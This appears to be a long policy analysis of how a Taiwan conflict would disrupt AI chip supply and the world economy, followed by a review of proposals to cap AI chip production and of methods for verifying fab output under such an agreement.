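Finished AI chips are much easier to transport than fuel. At 200 grams each, the 13 million B200-sized packages projected for 2026 would weigh 2,600 tonnes in total, or about 25 loads for a large cargo plane. A quarantine that stopped ships but let planes through might therefore have little effect on the supply of AI chips until the power failed. A full air and sea blockade would stop exports immediately.

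The Iran war of 2026 was a partial test of Taiwan's energy supply. Iranian attacks stopped production at the main gas complex in Qatar, which had provided around a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas. Taiwan avoided blackouts by buying replacement cargoes at high prices, according to Arab48 (2026). Its economy ministry later dismissed a warning from Intel's former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, that an energy cut-off could devastate the world economy, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). But the war only showed that Taiwan can replace a lost supplier, which wouldn't help if gas tankers couldn't reach its ports. Taiwan plans to have storage for 24 days of gas by 2027, less than two weeks more than it has now.

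Whether a blockade lasts would depend heavily on the United States. In CSIS's games without American intervention, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of inbound ships. In one game with American escorts, Taiwan's electricity production fell to 35% of normal and then recovered fully within 20 weeks, though more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. Two of the five games in which players could escalate freely turned into a general war. A blockade therefore seems unlikely to stay stable for a year.

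The chip shortage would outlast the blockade. TSMC takes about three months to turn a wafer into a finished processor, and a loss of power could ruin many unfinished wafers. Bloomberg Economics expects idled fabs to take months to resume exports. A three-month blockade could therefore mean six to nine months without normal deliveries.

### An invasion that leaves the fabs standing

An invasion would probably begin with missile strikes and cyberattacks, and China might also cut undersea cables. Fabs could lose power and water even if they weren't hit directly, and Bloomberg Economics notes that engineers may not want to work during a siege. Chip production would probably stop within days, much sooner than in a blockade.

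Memory makers in South Korea and the fabs in Arizona, Oregon and Ireland would keep running at first. But fighting around Taiwan would disrupt ports in South Korea, Japan and South-East Asia, and so disrupt the supply of materials. Most processors made in Arizona could not be packaged, because that step is still done in Taiwan.

If Taiwan held out, its fabs might need 6 to 18 months after the fighting to return to normal, depending on repairs and how many engineers had left. If China took the island, the United States and its allies would probably stop supplying parts for EUV machines, so China could not run the fabs near full capacity for long.

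If the captured fabs still worked, Washington could embargo them and lose the chips, or buy from them and let Beijing decide who gets supplied. The Baker Institute (2024) expects disruption in either case, and thinks a war or an embargo would cause a semiconductor shortage substantially worse than that of 2020–21.

### If the fabs are destroyed

Estimates of how long it would take to recover from the loss of Taiwan's fabs vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion predicting that microprocessor production would be at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

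AI chip production could recover much faster than the second estimate suggests, because it requires few wafers. If TSMC prioritized AI processors at its first two Arizona fabs, production could come close to its 2026 level by about 2029. EUV machines would not be the main obstacle, since making AI processors requires only a small share of them.

Packaging would be harder to replace. Nvidia could turn to Samsung or Intel for processors, but it would have to redesign its chips for their processes, which could take a year or longer. Training enough people without TSMC's staff in Taiwan would add to the delay. AI chip output would probably take two to four years to return to its 2026 level, and much longer to reach the level it would have had without a war.

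Makers of phones and other products would have to wait even longer for chips. If half of the roughly 300 EUV machines in use are in Taiwan, ASML would need almost two years to replace them at the production rate it plans for 2027. Chipmakers would also need to build dozens of fabs, each of which takes three to five years. Replacing all of Taiwan's advanced capacity could easily take five to ten years.

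AI companies don't expect chip production outside Taiwan to protect them soon. Anthropic wrote in an October 2026 filing to American regulators that efforts to build this capacity "remain in early stages" and may not materially reduce the risk in the foreseeable future, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. Companies preparing to sell shares have a legal incentive to list every risk, but the construction schedules support this warning.

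### How far behind would the world's stock of chips fall?

A supply cut would not affect the chips already in data centres. The number of AI chips at the end of a year is

starting stock + planned additions × (1 − share lost × fraction of the year without deliveries).

On the trend described earlier, the world will start 2027 with about 53 million H100-equivalents and add another 82 million during the year, for a total of 135 million. Suppose a conflict stops 90% of the additions for the whole year. Taiwan makes only 75–85% of the processors, but 90% is a reasonable figure because so much of the packaging is there too. The year then ends with

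53 + 82 × 0.1 ≈ 61 million.

That is slightly less than half of 135 million. On the trend, the world would have reached 61 million by late February 2027, so it would be about ten months behind.

The table covers different interruption lengths and shares lost, assuming that additions are spread evenly over each year and return to their planned level once deliveries resume.

| Time without deliveries | Stock on trend | Stock if 75% is lost | Stock if 90% is lost |
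|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 135 million | 120 million (2 months behind) | 117 million (2 months behind) |
| 6 months | 135 million | 104 million (3 months behind) | 98 million (4 months behind) |
| 12 months | 135 million | 74 million (8 months behind) | 61 million (10 months behind) |
| 24 months | 340 million | 125 million (13 months behind) | 82 million (18 months behind) |

The first three rows describe the end of 2027, and the last describes the end of 2028.

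The delay in months doesn't depend much on how fast the industry is growing. If the world added only 50 million chips in 2027, losing 90% of them would leave it with 58 million in total instead of 103 million, and it would still be about ten months behind.

Output after deliveries resume matters more. If output in 2028 returned to its planned level of about 205 million, the stock would reach 266 million by the end of that year and be only three months behind. This could happen if other countries kept building fabs and stockpiling machines during a blockade. If output in 2028 were only the 82 million originally planned for 2027, the stock would reach 143 million and be 11 months behind. The second case is more realistic because most conflicts would delay new fabs in Taiwan as well as stop existing ones.

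If a war at the start of 2027 destroyed the fabs, additions to the stock might be 8 million that year, 15 million in 2028 and 33 million in 2029. The stock would then be 109 million at the end of 2029, a level it would otherwise reach in October 2027. The delay would by then be more than two years and still growing.

A delay in the growth of the chip stock would not necessarily delay AI progress by the same amount. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need only about 0.3% of the 53 million for ninety days. AI companies could therefore train larger models than today's by using chips that now answer users' requests, or by renting more from other owners. They would also keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. A six-month interruption might hardly delay the next frontier model, but it would have more effect on how many people could use that model and on the models after it.

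Few people have tried to forecast how a war would affect AI timelines. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict would almost certainly slow AI by restricting computing power, and notes that many forecasts ignore the possibility of war. In *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money market, traders gave only an 18% chance that military research spending would outweigh the loss of chips. Neither is strong evidence, but both seem right that a war would slow AI, because extra research money can't buy many chips when few are for sale.

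### The cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output. A year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world output. Bloomberg's earlier estimate for a war, reported in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, was about $10 trillion.

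| Fall in first-year GDP | War | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The estimate combines lost chips, lost trade and a financial shock. It assumes that losing Taiwan removes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones, based on 2024 capacity. The blockade case assumes that industries that use chips cut their output roughly in proportion, on the theory that a product can't ship if one essential part is missing. The war case also assumes that US-China trade stops completely and that shipping disruption and Chinese export bans make the chip shortage worse.

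These figures could be too high, since manufacturers might have stockpiles and a real blockade would probably end in less than a year. They could also be too low, because the model doesn't include a crash specific to AI, even though TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion. If production stopped in every industry that depends on chips, the loss in a war would exceed 15% of world output.

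A crash could slow AI progress even after the fabs reopened. Data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, and investors who had just lost heavily on AI companies might fund fewer of them. Some of the chips missing from the model above would then never be made.

### Who would gain ground?

China's share of new chips would rise, but the United States would keep most of the existing ones. If Chinese designers' output grew 60% from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it would reach nearly 1.8 million in 2027. That would be about 2% of the 82 million H100-equivalents added if the trend continued, but over a fifth of the 8.2 million added after a 90% cut.

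American companies would start with a large lead. If the five largest owners still have 70% of the stock at the start of 2027, they will hold about 37 million H100-equivalents, while Chinese owners will hold fewer than 3 million. Even if American companies added nothing and China's stock grew 60% a year, China would not catch up until 2032. The United States could probably rebuild much of its chip supply before then.

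A war could also hurt Chinese chip production, which still depends on foreign machine parts and servicing. Bloomberg Economics assumes that supply disruptions in a war would leave Chinese manufacturers 30% short of chips. Chinese AI companies would probably also lose access to the computing they rent abroad. In its first few years, a war would probably slow AI progress in both countries but preserve the American lead.

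A negotiated end to the conflict might change this. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Washington could loosen export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, as part of a settlement. A government that didn't think advanced AI was very important might consider this a minor concession.

Governments would probably try to take control of scarce chips rather than slow down AI. Militaries would want computing power for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, and they could get it from existing data centres much sooner than from new fabs. The Defense Production Act already lets the United States government put defence orders ahead of civilian ones.

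Other countries would have to compete for the remaining chips. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* describes the American-led chip alliance founded in December 2025 as dividing countries into allies, which help make the technology, and clients, which only buy it. In a disruption, allies would be supplied first. But the alliance's founding declaration is not binding, and American customers might well be supplied before either group.

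If leaders decided during a war that AI could determine the outcome, both sides might attack fabs and data centres and develop AI in secret, with little time for safety research. The stock-and-flow model would then overestimate how much computing power survived, because it assumes that existing chips keep working.

### Do Taiwan's fabs deter an attack?

Many people in Taiwan call its chip industry a "silicon shield". The argument is that China would hesitate to attack because its own factories need Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

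The first part has some support in the economic estimates. Losing 11% of GDP would badly hurt China, and even a blockade would cost it almost 9%. But China's leaders may accept large economic losses for political reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted unification long before the AI boom and wants it regardless of any economic benefit. It adds that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using overseas foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips. With such a ban, China would have less to lose from a halt in TSMC's most advanced production, though Chinese factories would still need many ordinary chips.

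AI might make the fabs a reason for China to attack. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who heads the defence business of the software company Palantir, has argued that Beijing might seize Taiwan to stop American progress if it thought the US lead in AI had become too large, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机* (2026). That risk depends on how important China's leaders think advanced AI will be, and according to Lawfare, it is debatable whether they expect human-level AI soon. An invasion would also be extremely challenging and have a high risk of failure, according to an American intelligence assessment from March 2026 cited in the same newspaper report.

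The second part of the argument is about American intentions. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) accepts that the chip industry could draw the United States into a war, but thinks this would be a mistake. He also argues that TSMC's investment in Arizona could strengthen the American commitment by increasing the US stake in the company.

Taiwan's government takes nearly the opposite view, which is one reason it limits TSMC's fabs abroad. Both views could be right. Shared business interests may tie the United States to Taiwan at first, but it would have less to lose by staying out of a war once American fabs could supply most of the chips it needs. China would also gain less from cutting off Taiwan's exports.

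These effects should be small before 2030, because Taiwan will probably still have most of the world's leading-edge capacity. Taiwan's chips probably make China more cautious, but mostly because losing them would damage the wider economy. AI chips alone give China much less reason for caution, since export controls already deny it most of them.

### How a wartime shortage differs from an agreed cap

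A year-long blockade would reduce the supply of AI chips more sharply than many production caps would. If governments held output at the 2026 level of 33 million H100-equivalents a year from January 2027, the stock would reach 86 million by the end of 2027, compared with 61 million under the blockade. By the end of 2028, the stock would be 119 million under the cap, but at least 143 million after the blockade if deliveries resumed as assumed above, and output could keep growing.

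A cap on high-bandwidth memory or packaging would also barely affect phones, cars and medical equipment, whereas a war would stop the fabs that make chips for all of them.

*Slowing Moore's Law* notes that the chip industry developed during an unusually peaceful period for the countries that mattered most to it. There is therefore little evidence of how it would respond to a war. But governments that had lost their chip supply would very likely pay for new fabs at home, whatever the cost, and they would have no reason to stop once production returned to its old level.

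A cap also requires the United States and China to both accept limits and let each other check them. A war would leave Chinese fabs free to produce whatever they could and put American data centres under military secrecy. If the two governments later wanted a cap, they would trust each other less, and they would have to persuade more countries because more would have advanced fabs.

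## Proposals to limit chip production

In 2012 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could delay a dangerous technology, whole brain emulation, by regulating chip factories, or fabs. Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. It would take enormous computing power, which chips could supply only if they kept improving. That improvement depended on advanced fabs making chips cheaply in huge numbers, and those fabs were so few, large and expensive that governments could find and regulate them.

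Branwen expected other kinds of AI to depend more on ideas than on hardware, so he thought slower chips would make them more likely to arrive before brain emulation. AI has since turned out to need vast amounts of hardware, so his argument applies to it better than he expected. The estimates he cites for emulating a brain range from 10¹⁸ operations a second, which about 1,000 H100s can perform, to 10⁴³.

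Branwen argues that 60 years of reliable improvement in chips don't show that progress is unstoppable, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it and governments had subsidised chip research throughout. If research ended, he argues, makers could still get some more efficiency out of existing fabs, but the gains would soon level off. This is an argument for what would now be called a technology freeze.

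He also doubted that chips could be made in secret. Illegal drug labs can hide because they are small and simple, while a leading fab needs huge clean rooms and tens of megawatts of power. Counterfeit electronics are a more worrying comparison, because legitimate factories often make them on unreported extra shifts, and a licensed fab could break a production cap the same way.

Branwen examined only whether a slowdown in chip development was feasible. He did not recommend that governments impose one, and he warned that slower economic growth kills people. Anthony Berglas had already proposed a moratorium on faster computers, modeled on controls on nuclear fuel, but he later decided that restricting hardware wouldn't work.

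### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Critics in 2012 said that the countries with fabs would never agree to limit production. They argued that any government that restricted its own chipmakers would give the others an advantage, as with cuts in carbon emissions, and that China could keep making chips anyway.

Branwen largely agreed about China. He thought it very unlikely to join because its government depends on economic growth, its chip companies would be rich enough to defend themselves, and it sees international agreements as biased against it. He also expected China to claim the right to develop as the West had.

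He answered the wider objection by pointing out that people had once been just as sure that nuclear weapons would spread everywhere. Yet 67 years after Hiroshima he counted only eight nuclear powers, and several countries had given up their weapons or programmes. The newcomers' bombs were also crude by American and Russian standards. He concluded that governments can control cutting-edge technology much more easily than designs that are decades old. Keeping up with chip progress is harder still, because a country would have to make better chips every couple of years, as if each new nuclear power had to keep doubling the size of its bombs.

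The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation fits newcomers better than leaders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five established nuclear powers keep their weapons, so they had good reason to support it, whereas a chip cap would restrict the countries that are furthest ahead. In both cases, less advanced technology can also be good enough. A simple atomic bomb can destroy a city, and China's 7 nm-class chips can train models far above some proposed treaty limits.

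Treaties in which leading powers limited themselves are better precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 capped the United States and the Soviet Union at 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each.

### What later proposals would limit

Most later proposals restrict the use of chips or access to them, but not how many are made. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. A single H100 chip can perform 10²¹ FLOP in about a month. Governments would have to report the locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty would not limit how many chips fabs could make.

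The treaty bans possessing and using models above the limit as well as training them. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that large, and anyone can download some of them. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the limit, read literally, would hardly apply to their models.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would limit who can buy the best AI chips. An international agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI properly, and chip exporters would refuse to supply large quantities to countries that failed. The scheme would build on American export controls and need only a few participants at first, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control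 the key steps of production. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China.

Because chips go out of date within a few years and buyers have to keep buying new ones, the agreement would have some leverage over a country that wants to compete at the frontier. It would have much less over a country that wanted to do a 10²⁴ FLOP run with chips it already owned. It also would not reduce the world's supply of chips, because exporters could sell the same chips to approved buyers.

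Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found caps on chip production in only two. One is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. According to their survey, the paper combines a production cap with chip tracking, export controls on chips and fab equipment, and a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep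 using older models trained above the limit, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Two other plans in the survey, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, set a much higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The table converts each limit into the number of H100s that would reach it in ninety days, using the earlier figure of 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip over that period.

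| Proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | H100s to reach it in 90 days | Rule for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ | 320 | no production limit |
| Belfield | none fixed | – | exports only to approved countries |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | production cap |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 320 | tracking, with an optional production cap |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | no production cap |
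| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | no production cap |

### How the MIRI draft treats chipmaking

The MIRI draft includes some version of all four kinds of limit. The compute cap is the main one. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the fab to a declared data centre, and production would have to stop at any plant they couldn't monitor. The United States and China would run the agreement together through an Executive Council, and could also limit yearly production. This limit would be meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, without building up a stockpile that would help a country that later left the agreement.

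The draft gives no number for this limit. If AI chips last six years, replacing a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents would take about 9 million a year, or a little over a quarter of 2026's output.

Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but any sale of equipment for making them would need the Executive Council's consent, even within one country. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block new machines for making AI chips throughout the coalition. If either used this veto consistently, it would in effect cap the coalition's capacity to make AI chips.

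The equipment rule, however, would let members freely trade equipment for making non-AI chips, so a foundry could buy EUV machines to make phone chips and later use them to make AI processors. The draft leaves the exact list of equipment to an annex, which would have to address this gap.

Another article restricts research on making AI chips and on designing faster or more efficient ones. If officials banned that research outright, the ban would be stricter than the technology freeze described earlier, because it would also stop designers from improving chips made with an old process.

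Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but could not easily sign an agreement, because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one Taiwan already has for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections.

### Monitored production or a complete halt?

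Scher and colleagues propose letting AI chip production continue, mainly because the chips are useful. Hospitals, companies and ordinary users could keep running existing AI models, and would need new chips as old ones failed. Being allowed to make and own chips would also give countries a reason to join. Even a halt would require inspections to check that fabs were not making AI chips.

One proposal is to ban production of all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat halting production as a last resort, and think it would be feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers.

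The main argument for eliminating AI chips altogether is that it would lengthen breakout time, the time a country would need to build dangerous AI after abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A country that still had chips could act much faster. One million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, and American companies will probably own about 37 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

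For years, halting chip production alone would do little to lengthen breakout time, because a country that left the agreement could use the chips it already had. A long breakout time requires getting rid of existing chips, which would cost far more and be much harder to negotiate.

A halt in production would help more with smuggling. At an output of 33 million H100-equivalents a year, losing track of one in 100,000 would leave about 330 missing, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in ninety days. No tracking system is likely to be that accurate. But far more chips have already leaked from the existing stock. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a careful search of public information, enough for about 3,000 such runs at once.

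Monitored production therefore looks like the better choice for the first few years, as long as governments also look for the missing chips. The case for halting production becomes stronger if they later find most of those chips and new production becomes the main source of leaks.

### Why a production cap can't enforce a training limit

If governments cut production to 1% of its 2025 level, or 130,000 H100-equivalents a year, one year's output could still support about 400 simultaneous runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, each lasting ninety days. Even if production stopped, the chips already in data centres could support many thousands of these runs.

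Even the looser limits on training runs are too low for a chip shortage to enforce. A 10²⁷ FLOP run takes 320,000 H100s for ninety days, or 0.6% of the stock expected at the end of 2026. Several companies own many times that number.

The MIRI draft would enforce its limit by monitoring clusters of chips. Any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. At the slower 16-bit rate used in the table, they would take about five years.

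*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also propose limiting computing speed, which comes closer to limiting the size of a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten give the two limits as 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A production cap could make such clusters more expensive, but someone would still have to inspect data centres to check for them.

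### What a production cap could slow

A cap could still slow the growth of total computing power. The table extends the earlier example, in which a cap holds output at 33 million H100-equivalents a year from January 2027. It compares the resulting stock with what would exist if the recent trend continued, and shows the size of a training run that uses 1% of the stock for ninety days. The figures do not account for chips wearing out.

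| End of year | Stock on trend | Stock under cap | 1% run on trend (FLOP) | 1% run under cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 340 million | 119 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | 2.1 billion | 185 million | 6.6 × 10²⁸ | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |

The projected gap of nearly twelve times in 2030 is almost certainly too large. 2.1 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 3,300 gigawatts if each used as much power as those in Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. Even if chips became four times as efficient, they would need over 800 gigawatts, so growth will probably slow before 2030 with or without an agreement. This cap seems more likely to produce a gap of three to five times.

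The effect on the largest training run is also uncertain, because a production cap would not stop a developer from using more than 1% of the stock. A government or group of companies that put 10% into one run could do ten times as much computing. A cap would limit total computing more reliably. Chips used in a giant training run would be unavailable for experiments or for answering users' requests, and with supply fixed, developers would have to outbid other users for them.

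It is hard to predict which activity would shrink most under a production cap. Companies that needed revenue might keep serving customers and run fewer experiments, which would slow research. Companies in a close race might protect their experiments instead, leaving users with higher prices and tighter limits. A government that specifically wanted to slow the most capable models would therefore need a compute cap as well.

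Better training methods would offset part of the effect of limiting chip production. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so their draft also restricts research on training methods.

A temporary cap might have a lasting effect if growth didn't catch up afterwards. Branwen found some evidence for this in the floods that hit Thailand's hard-drive factories in October 2011. Before the floods, the price of storage had been halving about once a year. Backblaze, an online backup company, reported paying 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and not seeing that price again until September 2013. When prices began falling again, they fell from a higher level and more slowly than before.

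The floods may not have caused all of this, because drive makers were also merging, and only three remained. AI chips could well recover faster, because research could continue under a production cap unless governments restricted it too, and buyers would be ready to pay. A two-year cap might delay computing growth by less than two years if chipmakers spent the time preparing new fabs. To prevent that, governments would need to limit fabs and equipment as well as output.

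### Which chips would count?

A production cap needs a definition that officials can apply to a chip before anyone has used it. The MIRI draft defines two categories, but neither is precise enough. "Advanced computer chips" are made on a 28 nm process or better, which would include the processors in phones, laptops and many cars. "AI chips" are designed mainly for AI or can be effectively repurposed for it by their owners. The draft's examples of AI chips include graphics processors and neural processing units (NPUs), and most new phones contain both.

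Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others. They propose measuring the computing power of a whole cluster, so that a phone or a gaming computer falls far below the limit. This works for data centres but not for fabs, because a fab's operator can't know whether a chip will be used alone in someone's home or alongside 10,000 others.

The most useful measure for a single chip is probably total processing performance (TPP), which the draft also uses to define an H100-equivalent:

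TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each number has half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. Makers therefore can't change a chip's TPP just by quoting its speed in a different format.

Phones are easy to exclude. A phone chip that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a total processing performance (TPP) of 320, or 2% of an H100's. Laptop processors usually score only a little higher.

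Gaming cards are harder to exempt. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025, has about 0.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, while the H20, which Nvidia made for Chinese data centres, has only 0.15 times. A threshold based on computing power alone therefore can't include the H20 and leave out the RTX 5090.

High-bandwidth memory helps to separate them, since the H20 has it and gaming cards don't. A workable rule might count two groups of chips:

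- chips with high-bandwidth memory and at least a tenth of an H100's TPP
- chips with any other memory and at least half of an H100's TPP

The rule would cover the H20 but not phones, ordinary PCs or the RTX 5090. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is harder to classify. Huawei calls its memory high-bandwidth, but it is probably closer to the low-power DRAM in phones. The chip would fall into the first group if officials accepted Huawei's label. Otherwise, it would be right at the second group's threshold, at about half an H100. Lowering that threshold to 0.45 of an H100 would cover the chip, but the next generation of gaming cards might also exceed it. Governments could then give gaming cards a separate quota, or require makers to sell them without the fast connections that large clusters need.

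Makers could also split one large processor into several small ones, each below the threshold, and let customers connect them. The rule would therefore need to cover the combined computing power of the dies in a package and their computing power per square millimetre, as American export controls have since 2023. Someone could still collect gaming cards. About 800 RTX 5090s would match the raw computing power of 320 H100s, though their slower connections would make training less efficient. The MIRI draft's limit on clusters would cover such a collection, but inspectors would have to find it to enforce the limit.

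The cap would cover few chips. Belfield cites a 2024 estimate that top AI chips made up less than 1% of all chips more advanced than 7 nm, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Their share has risen since, but the 13 million B200-sized packages projected for 2026 are still far fewer than the more than a billion phones sold each year. Because each AI chip is so big, they take up a larger share of wafers than of chips.

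## Checking that fabs keep to a limit

If the United States and China agreed to cap chip production, each would want proof that the other's fabs were keeping to the limit. Few sites would need checking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to the commentary in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The main difficulty is counting millions of chips accurately in factories whose owners guard their methods closely.

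### Following chips from the wafer to the data centre

Each government would first declare its fabs, memory plants and packaging plants, listing each plant's machines and production capacity. Inspectors would then compare the buildings with their floor plans to check for undeclared rooms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) borrows this check from nuclear inspections and adds monitoring of what a fab buys. Inspectors could also compare the EUV machines on the floor with ASML's delivery records. A module with 20,000 wafer starts a month needs only eight or nine EUV machines, so an extra one would be easy to notice. These checks would provide most of the verification needed for a capacity cap.

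A production cap also requires counting wafers. Fabs carry them in sealed boxes of up to 25 and already log each box's route from machine to machine. Inspectors could watch the entrances and exits with cameras and compare their count with the log. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests continuous monitoring of this kind and cites the precedent of the START treaty on nuclear weapons, which allowed continuous monitoring at certain sites.

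The same production line can make phone processors and AI processors, so inspectors would have to tell them apart. A wafer holds roughly 60 large AI dies but perhaps 600 phone dies, a difference anyone can see. Smaller AI dies are harder to recognise, and inspectors would need the design to identify them. Chips are easier to identify after packaging. The treaty notes at If Anyone Builds It list a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits as the signs of a current AI chip. Inspectors could also send random samples to a laboratory. Commercial firms already do this work. TechInsights' *Compliance and Supply Chain Monitor*, for example, offers subscribers teardowns that identify a chip's fab and its American export-control category. A laboratory could also use samples to check a technology freeze, by measuring how densely the transistors are packed.

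Inspectors would next compare the fab's output with the records of the packaging and memory plants, then follow the finished chips to data centres. Under the MIRI draft, governments would register every sizeable cluster of AI chips by location, type and serial number, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

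At a data centre, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance that n checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors who make 300 checks have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing. To have the same chance of noticing that 320 are missing, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in ninety days, they would need about 940 checks, which is still manageable. But if those 320 were missing from a worldwide stock of 20 million, they would need nearly 190,000 checks.

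Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined state, and suggest giving each chip a secret cryptographic key. The key could also help prove where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think exporters could start using this method in about a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, probably because they are considering a tougher opponent, a government that physically has the chip and is trying to extract the key.

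### What a wafer count can prove

Suppose a company declares 20,000 wafer starts a month for AI processors. Each wafer has room for 60 dies, 80% of the dies work, and each finished package needs two, as Nvidia's B200 does. These numbers are illustrative. The output should be

20,000 × 60 × 0.80 ÷ 2 = 480,000 packages a month,

or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Inspectors can count the wafers and packages themselves, but they have to rely on the company for the yield. Yield varies by product and rises as workers gain experience. If inspectors know only that it is between 75% and 85%, they can't say exactly how many packages to expect. The table shows what they could conclude if the packaging plant reported 450,000 packages.

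| True yield | Working dies | Possible packages | Packages unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 900,000 | 450,000 | 0 |
| 80% | 960,000 | 480,000 | 30,000 |
| 85% | 1,020,000 | 510,000 | 60,000 |

So the report could be entirely honest, or enough dies could be missing to make 60,000 packages a month, equivalent to 150,000 H100s. This error of about 6% in either direction is tolerable for a production cap, because a country that exceeded its quota by 6% would gain little. But it is far too large for keeping chips out of unmonitored hands, because 150,000 H100-equivalents could do about 470 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at once. To be sure that fewer than 320 H100-equivalents, the number needed for one such run, went missing each month, inspectors would have to know the yield to within about 0.02 percentage points.

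Timing can also mislead inspectors. A processor takes about three months to make, so chips packaged in April come from wafers started in January. If wafer starts were growing by 5% a month, comparing the chips packaged in April with the wafers started that month would show a false shortfall of 14%. Inspectors would have to follow each batch through the fab instead of comparing monthly totals.

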